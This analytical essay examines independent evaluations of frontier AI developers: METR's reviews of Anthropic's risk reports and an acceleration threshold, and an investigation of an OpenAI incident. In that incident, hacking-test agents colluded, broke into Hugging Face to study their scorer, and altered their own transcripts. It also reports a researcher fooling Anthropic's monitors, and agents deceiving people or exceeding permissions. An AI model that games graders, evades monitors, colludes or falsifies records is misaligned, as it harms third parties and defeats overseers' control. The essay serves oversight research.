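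In August 2026, Anthropic published a much longer report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Anthropic's leading Mythos model and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

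The argument about misalignment had become more detailed since the pilot. The eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separate misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it had.

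Putting invented numbers on these phrases shows which claim a reviewer should examine most closely. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of unnoticed, pervasive misalignment, and the safeguards would contain it 60% of the time, the chance that it exists and is not contained is 0.8%. If the real chance of such misalignment is 10%, this rises to 4%. Improving the safeguards from 60% to 80% would only halve either figure. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from Anthropic's confidence that it would have noticed the misalignment, which METR had criticised in both earlier sabotage reviews. Anthropic now listed among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

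Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report because they had started work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

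This agreement is more conditional than the one in the pilot, when METR had asked for further evidence and interviewed an employee. These reviewers saw only the report, so in effect they judged that the risk is low if the facts in it are right. They could find gaps in its reasoning and contradictions between its parts, but they could not have noticed if Anthropic had consistently misreported how often its monitoring caught misbehaviour.

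### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The automated research section of the August report led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold. The threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", is in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions:

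- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research;
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to the public report, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

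METR had access to both versions and used figures from the private one to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The arithmetic supports METR. A company makes a year's worth of progress in about 185 days at 1.97 times the old rate, and in about 183 days at twice the old rate. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR's own later measurement of Anthropic's acceleration, based mainly on benchmark scores, had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

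In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then.

Both parts can be true because the threshold measures the speed of progress, while the verdict on risk concerns what particular models could do. Suppose a river is three metres below the top of a flood wall and normally rises 10 centimetres a day in the wet season, which leaves the town 30 days to prepare. If the rate doubles to 20 centimetres a day, the town is still dry but has only 15 days left, so an alarm set to sound when the rate doubles is working properly.

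Anthropic's July models could pose little danger themselves and still help build more dangerous ones sooner than anyone had planned for. A threshold that Anthropic could cross only once its models were dangerous would give no early warning, so METR's finding that the risk was low is no reason to think Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's position was still defensible. Its best estimate was below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic's "not yet" is also compatible with METR's "plausibly". If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above two, it could correctly say that it had probably not crossed the threshold, and METR could correctly call a crossing plausible.

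The choice of baseline also favours Anthropic. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas measurements of acceleration usually use the average rate over some earlier period. Suppose a company's models gained 12 points a year on some index in an ordinary period and 15 in its best one. A current rate of 24 points a year is twice the first rate but only 1.6 times the second, so the company could have doubled its recent pace without crossing the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR recognised that relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

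Anthropic had also set the threshold in advance, shown METR the passage that undercut its public wording, and accepted a review that disagreed with it. In early November, it told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its findings, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

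The public wording is harder to defend. Readers told "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell whether Anthropic thought the chance of having crossed that threshold was 40% or 1%. Anthropic admitted to lower confidence but didn't say how close the estimate was. It has a reasonable case for keeping technical details from competitors, but the statement that a factor of more than two was plausible would not have helped them build anything.

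A 40% chance of a crossing would justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as a new assessment, but perhaps not a halt to development. Anthropic's policy already takes the cautious approach to the cause of the acceleration, since it requires only a "plausible" link to AI.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted findings, went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra based this partly on a separate measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a later date than Anthropic's August report. If progress was still accelerating, Anthropic could have been below the threshold in July and above it in October, and both Cotra and Anthropic could have been right. Cotra's claim also depends on the baseline, since a doubling from a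 slow period isn't necessarily a doubling from Anthropic's fastest period.

### Threats left out and facts unchecked

A developer that writes the argument also decides which threats to include. In the pilot, Anthropic assessed nine routes to sabotage and found little risk in each. If the chance of catastrophe by each route were at most 0.1%, the chance by at least one of the nine would be at most 0.9%. That limit wouldn't cover a route nobody had thought of, and even good evidence about the nine can't show whether such a route exists.

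A good reviewer can find some of the gaps in a developer's risk argument. In the pilot, METR pointed out that a model might do harm by steering safety researchers towards less useful work, while Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might spoil particular experiments. In May, METR noticed that the argument left out the possibility of rapid acceleration before full automation. By August, Anthropic had made the sufficiency of its threat modelling one of its eight claims, which at least gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. But METR found those gaps while working through an argument that Anthropic had organised, and a reviewer doing that is more likely to notice a missing step than a whole topic the argument leaves out. An evaluator that drew up its own list of threats before reading the report would be less influenced by the developer's list.

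The pilot excluded some subjects by design. For example, Anthropic did not try to cover help for novices who want to make biological weapons, so METR's agreement that the sabotage risk was very low did not apply to that danger.

A reviewer also depends on the developer for facts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." A reviewer who has the private version can check what the developer left out of the public one, as METR did over the factor of two. To find something the developer left out of both versions, a reviewer needs other sources inside the company.

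METR tried to find such sources in the pilot by asking to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. If one in ten relevant employees had known something that contradicted Anthropic's answers, interviewing one at random would have had a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and interviewing 20 would have had an 88% chance. Volunteers are also not a random sample, and people with something awkward to report may be the least willing to come forward.

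METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute went into Opus 4 compared with earlier models. Anthropic used these estimates to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors. METR asked whether any employee had raised concerns about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its policy, but an employee could have noticed a problem without reporting it.

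Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure shows that a developer can misinform a reviewer unintentionally. Anthropic corrected it only because METR asked a follow-up question, and METR could not ask one about every answer. Even in the November review, for which Anthropic supplied extensive internal data, METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for them.

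## Assessments made inside a company

In an assessment made inside a company, the evaluator decides what to ask, requests internal data, interviews staff and writes its own conclusion about the developer. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, alongside its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. METR's review judged Anthropic's argument about its models as of 15 July, while for the assessment METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October.

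An evaluator that frames the question itself can investigate things the developer left out of its argument, but it loses a useful check. When METR reviews a developer's report, one organisation writes the argument and another looks for mistakes in it. When METR makes its own assessment, it does both jobs, and if much of the evidence is private, few other people can find what METR missed.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly establish whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR would assess each company in turn, using capability tests, real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the company, and then combine the results in a public report.

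### Four companies in early 2026

METR's first exercise of this kind, in February and March 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR got access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information such as how the company used them. METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". That forecast is hard to score because it gives no probability or date, but it is a reason not to rely on the reassuring half of the conclusion for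 long.

METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a hidden deployment would need. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

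METR also tested Anthropic's monitors from the inside. One of its researchers spent weeks at the company acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A real agent would have found this much harder, because the best models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR could not have learned this by testing a public model. The finding would no longer hold if future models could plan such an attack without writing anything down.

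### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second assessment was narrower. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, and by how much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

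Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's financial interests were mixed, because fast progress worries regulators but attracts investors. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

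The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The chart included models that Anthropic never released. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

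| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
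| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

Bot Mutiny gives all of these figures. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives all but the 1.4, which also appears in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained in one year roughly what they would previously have gained in two. The overall judgement of "about 2" is a separate estimate, in which METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. For this estimate, METR compared the current pace with the average over the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani shortened the result to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which sounds like a comparison with a single moment.

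### How firm the measurement is

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 lies well above 1, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. But the interval is reliable only if METR chose a sound method. The central estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration. The 95% interval alone therefore makes the measurement look more certain than it is.

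METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their models would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is. The choice of figure matters because at 1.4 a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 17 months, compared with almost 23 months at 1.9.

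*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors) reports that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. With public models alone, Mowshowitz thought, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain.

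A single jump can look much like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, except that it jumps an extra 7 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise by about 25 points, or 1.7 times the steady rate.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, offers a plausible reason for such a jump. The model may have belonged to a new, larger tier and used more computing power than the trend would predict. Progress would then slow again in later models as computing power returned to trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's.

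dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos gave 1.69. dprkay accepted that METR had ruled out a jump alone, and suspected that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had reached 2 only recently. These fits use few models with large measurement errors, and dprkay acknowledged that the pattern might be noise.

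All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. As with time horizons, a doubling here does not necessarily mean a doubling on messier work, such as choosing a research direction. METR also found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues had the same problem with public models two weeks later.

### From a faster pace to its cause

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace, and without it the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. AI's contribution varies widely within the uncertainty METR described. If the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old pace and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has added 0.15 times the old pace. If the pace has tripled and AI accounts for 90% of the increase, AI has added 1.8 times the old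 pace, twelve times as much.

An experiment would be the best way to find the cause. Anthropic could choose half of its research teams at random and have them use last year's models for three months. But few companies would accept the delay, and many researchers no longer want to work without current tools. The experiment could also understate AI's effect, because teams share discoveries, so those with the old models would benefit from the work of the others.

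Existing records could provide weaker evidence. If a new model reaches some teams a month before others, an evaluator can check whether those teams speed up first. An evaluator can also compare stages of model development. If AI is responsible, the stages where agents do most of the work should have accelerated more than those where they do little. METR published no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

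METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Interviews are a good way to find possible causes, since a researcher may know about a change in training that doesn't show up in any chart, but they can't reliably show how much each cause contributed when several occurred together. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff estimated AI's effect at as much as 12 times. METR gave the polls little weight because the respondents had not thought much about their answers.

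METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". METR had pointed out in its May review that AI could greatly speed up research before it could make such contributions.

Output figures also leave the effect on research uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Even if every line were as useful as before, the effect on research would depend on how well code can substitute for other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while everything else took as long as before, the researcher would work 1.8 times as fast. If researchers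 could replace some of their other work with extra code, such as by running many experiments instead of carefully planning one, they would work 2.8 times as fast under a standard economic model.

### Rival explanations

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before they train a large model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

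Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Progress doubles if both inputs double, but rises by a factor of 1.46 if only labour doubles, so on this calculation AI accounts for 46% of the increase.

But other comparisons within the same model give different answers. If AI's contribution disappeared and the extra computing power stayed, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.37, so AI would account for 63% of the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worth buying, the whole doubling is due to AI. All three answers use the same facts, so an estimate such as 80% means little unless the evaluator says which comparison it used.

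The argument also starts from Anthropic's incentives, but records of how much computing power its researchers used for experiments would be better evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. That might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

A different explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change in training methods. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) points to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. The best scores on the Epoch index then began rising about twice as fast, which nostalgebraist attributes to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not begin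 improving about twice as fast until late 2025.

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. So a company's progress can double without much help from AI, and Anthropic's may have doubled a year later for the same reason. METR partly agreed, since it thought causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But its 80% figure applies to the *current* pace, which could have a different cause. A new training method may give a company a burst of progress that fades as researchers use up the easy improvements, and AI assistance could then sustain the pace without any visible change in the trend.

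If a new training method were the whole cause, the trend on the chart should have changed once and then stayed straight or flattened. If AI were the main cause and each model helped more than the last, the trend should keep getting steeper. A single year of scores is too little to show which is happening.

Hiring is another possible explanation for an acceleration. Of the 11 researchers that METR quoted, dprkay counted one who called hiring the biggest factor and another who put it among the two biggest. Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so this explanation works only if hiring sped up or the new people were unusually productive. A third researcher favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

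The rival explanations can all be true at once. Suppose that a change in training methods, extra experiments and hiring each raised the pace by 10%. Together they would raise it by a third, and AI would need to raise it by only another 50% for it to double.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold if it is doubling overall progress. The argument has three steps:

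1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Better methods need both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement. Two to three times the improvement therefore requires four to nine times the labour.
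3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

Such a speed-up would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. It would achieve far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely accomplish ten times as much as one.

The second step is the most doubtful, because it assumes no extra computing power for experiments. If Anthropic increased computing power in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli thinks it would, a threefold improvement in methods would need three times the labour rather than nine. Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to staff reports of about twelve. This adds little support for the estimate, since both figures are very uncertain and METR had good reasons to discount the staff reports.

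Greenblatt had considered a smaller claim earlier in the year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, including in meetings. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to raise the pace of progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's result therefore surprised someone who had studied the question closely. That is a reason for him to raise his estimate, but also a reason to check the result more carefully for errors.

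### OpenAI and Google

Other developers provide a rough test of METR's attribution, because their researchers also use agents. According to nostalgebraist, progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at a roughly steady rate since. If agents now doubled the rate of progress wherever researchers used them heavily, OpenAI's trend should have steepened again.

OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. From a chart that OpenAI published, dprkay concluded that the company's 90th-percentile researcher by AI spending was using $7,500 worth a day by 15 August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. If such spending were enough to double the pace of research, the effect should eventually show in OpenAI's scores.

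Any speedup from agents may not have had time to appear in OpenAI's public models. Training a model takes months, so work that agents did in August might not affect a public model until the following year. The public index also leaves out any unreleased models OpenAI was using internally, and unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's steady trend is therefore a reason to doubt that agents double a company's progress as soon as researchers adopt them, but it doesn't show that they had no such effect at Anthropic.

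An agent can save a researcher time without succeeding 80% of the time. If an experiment takes two hours to write and five minutes to check, an agent that gets it right only half the time still saves nearly an hour on average. The very short 80% horizons that Naam's comparison implied for OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks may therefore be easier to reconcile with a doubling of progress at a similar company than they look.

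Spending on AI and success rates on employees' tasks don't measure how fast a company's models are improving, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google has accelerated as much as Anthropic. To compare the three, an evaluator would need to score their models on the same benchmarks, use the same baseline period, and date unreleased models by when employees began using them.

### How far the trend can be extended

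According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces their successors, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

On METR's chart, dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. If the index stood at zero in October 2026, these would be the gains under three assumptions:

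| Assumption | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to its old pace | 8 points | 15 points |
| Progress continues at the current pace | 15 points | 29 points |
| The pace doubles every six months | 21 points | 63 points |

After six months, a steady pace and a compounding one differ by only about 6 points. The scores are uncertain enough that one unusually good or bad model could hide much of that difference. After a year the difference would be 34 points and easy to detect, but by then the developer would already have built the more capable models.

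Projecting the current pace forward a few months is reasonable, because several models support it and none of the proposed causes is likely to disappear suddenly. Projecting a growing pace forward a year is much harder to justify, because it assumes that AI is the main cause, that each new model will help researchers more than the last, and that nothing else will limit them. The public evidence for the first assumption is weak, and the other two are forecasts.

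Other possible limits might not show up in a search for current bottlenecks. dprkay points out that spending on AI per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price. Reinforcement learning may already use so much of training compute that its share cannot double again. Cotra's own argument contains another limit, because researchers need more and more help from AI just to maintain the faster pace as easy ideas run out.

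None of these limits is certain to stop the acceleration, and a developer that waits for the table's 12-month figures will lose a year of preparation. It could instead decide now what it will do if its models gain more than 20 points by April 2027, and let an evaluator check the scores.

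## Investigations after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

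Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. They reported that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents already knew how to produce a correct answer to every task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check the records of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by just submitting the answers.

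An outsider could not have learned this from the break-in alone. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents took, but only OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning.

### Six days and seven questions

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

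- Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they actively conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some of the blame from its models to the test. It was still a fair question, and the answer appears to be yes. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require.

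OpenAI's figures also support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. The association is very strong, but difficult tasks would probably produce more discussion even among honest agents. Measuring how much the impossible tasks contributed to the attack would require running the test again without them. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident.

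METR's earlier proposal was much broader. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a second stage to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of this narrower kind.

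### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI supplied the evidence, so the investigators needed to know how much was missing. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. By the third visit they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files. Once the fragments were reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

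To check the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the exact action in which an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

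This is a good test that other evaluators could copy. One of the 100 sampled messages was unaccounted for, so missing agents could still have written about 5% of the messages. "Well over 95%" is therefore slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies, though the difference hardly matters here. An earlier version of the test had shown that the roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated that test, estimated the share at about 30%, and then supplied the larger collection.

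The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board. The investigators drew their sample from that board, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used it. The investigators did find agents exchanging information elsewhere, but thought these exchanges were a small minority of the communication.

The extra visits changed the findings considerably. After the first, the investigators wrote a draft saying that they could not draw confident conclusions. They learned only on the third that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had stopped after the planned two days, the public account of the incident would have lacked one of its most worrying features.

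### Altered transcripts and an AI analyst

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contain places where the record does not show what the agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But a search is most likely to find the obvious cases, and this one missed some that the investigators already knew about. If it caught only half, about 15% of the transcripts would contain alterations.

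The alterations would not cast much doubt on the main account, because hundreds of agents described the attack in their reasoning and messages, and Hugging Face's own investigation separately found traces of OpenAI's systems. They matter more for negative findings. If a transcript shows no sign that an agent did something, the agent may have done it and changed the record.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript was one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI.

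GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had written an innocent-looking description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. One analysis agent reported the problem, but a second suggested that the first might have overstated it, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

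The analysis agents also did the tracing in the completeness test. That work is fairly easy to check, because a person can open the transcript and see whether the message is there. It is much harder to check a claim that something never happened in 1,300 transcripts, or a judgement about an agent's main motive. For these, the investigators could have asked people to review a random sample of the model's classifications and published how often the reviewers agreed with them. They could also have checked the classifications with a model from another developer, though it might share some of the same weaknesses.

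### What the investigation established

The conclusions differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them:

| Conclusion | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents were in unauthorised contact, and about 700 joined the attack | Established, with approximate numbers | Messages and transcripts match |
| Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Established | They wrote this in their reasoning |
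| Agents altered some records of their own actions | Established | At least 96 transcripts contain clear evidence |
| The main motive was to learn how the scorer worked | Probable | An AI model classified the motives, and people did not check them closely |
| Impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour | Probable | The association is strong, but nobody ran an experiment |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Probable | Searches found only weak examples, but could have missed better-hidden ones |
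| The incident was part of a wider pattern | Not examined | Outside the agreed questions |
| Training produced the behaviour in a particular way | Not examined | Outside the agreed questions |
| Safeguards worked, or would have worked | Not examined | Outside the agreed questions |
| The agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Not examined | Outside the agreed questions |

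The finding about motives comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. The analysis model classified 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 were classified as wanting both. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

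OpenAI's report instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Given the overlap, both accounts can be partly right, but the difference matters for prevention. A developer that thought its agents were only looking for the answers might concentrate on keeping answers off the internet, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

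OpenAI's report, published the same day, covers much of what the investigators had agreed to leave out. The investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of these subjects.

The most damaging part is the list of missed warnings. During training in May, agents had already begun leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents then caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had set up the message board they later used in the attack.

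The repairs had removed the old messages and closed some routes, but not changed what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It had several signals and at least one incident before the attack on Hugging Face, but its senior responders did not recognise their significance.

OpenAI also reviewed past training to find out how the behaviour arose. It found that agents sometimes received rewards after cheating or probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. The rewards are a plausible explanation, since rewarding a behaviour tends to make it more frequent. But OpenAI chose the training runs and designed the searches after it knew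 what it was looking for. An outsider would want to see whether the same trends appeared in models that did not take part in the incident.

The claims about safeguards are more reassuring than the evidence supports. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off its usual protections against dangerous hacking. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

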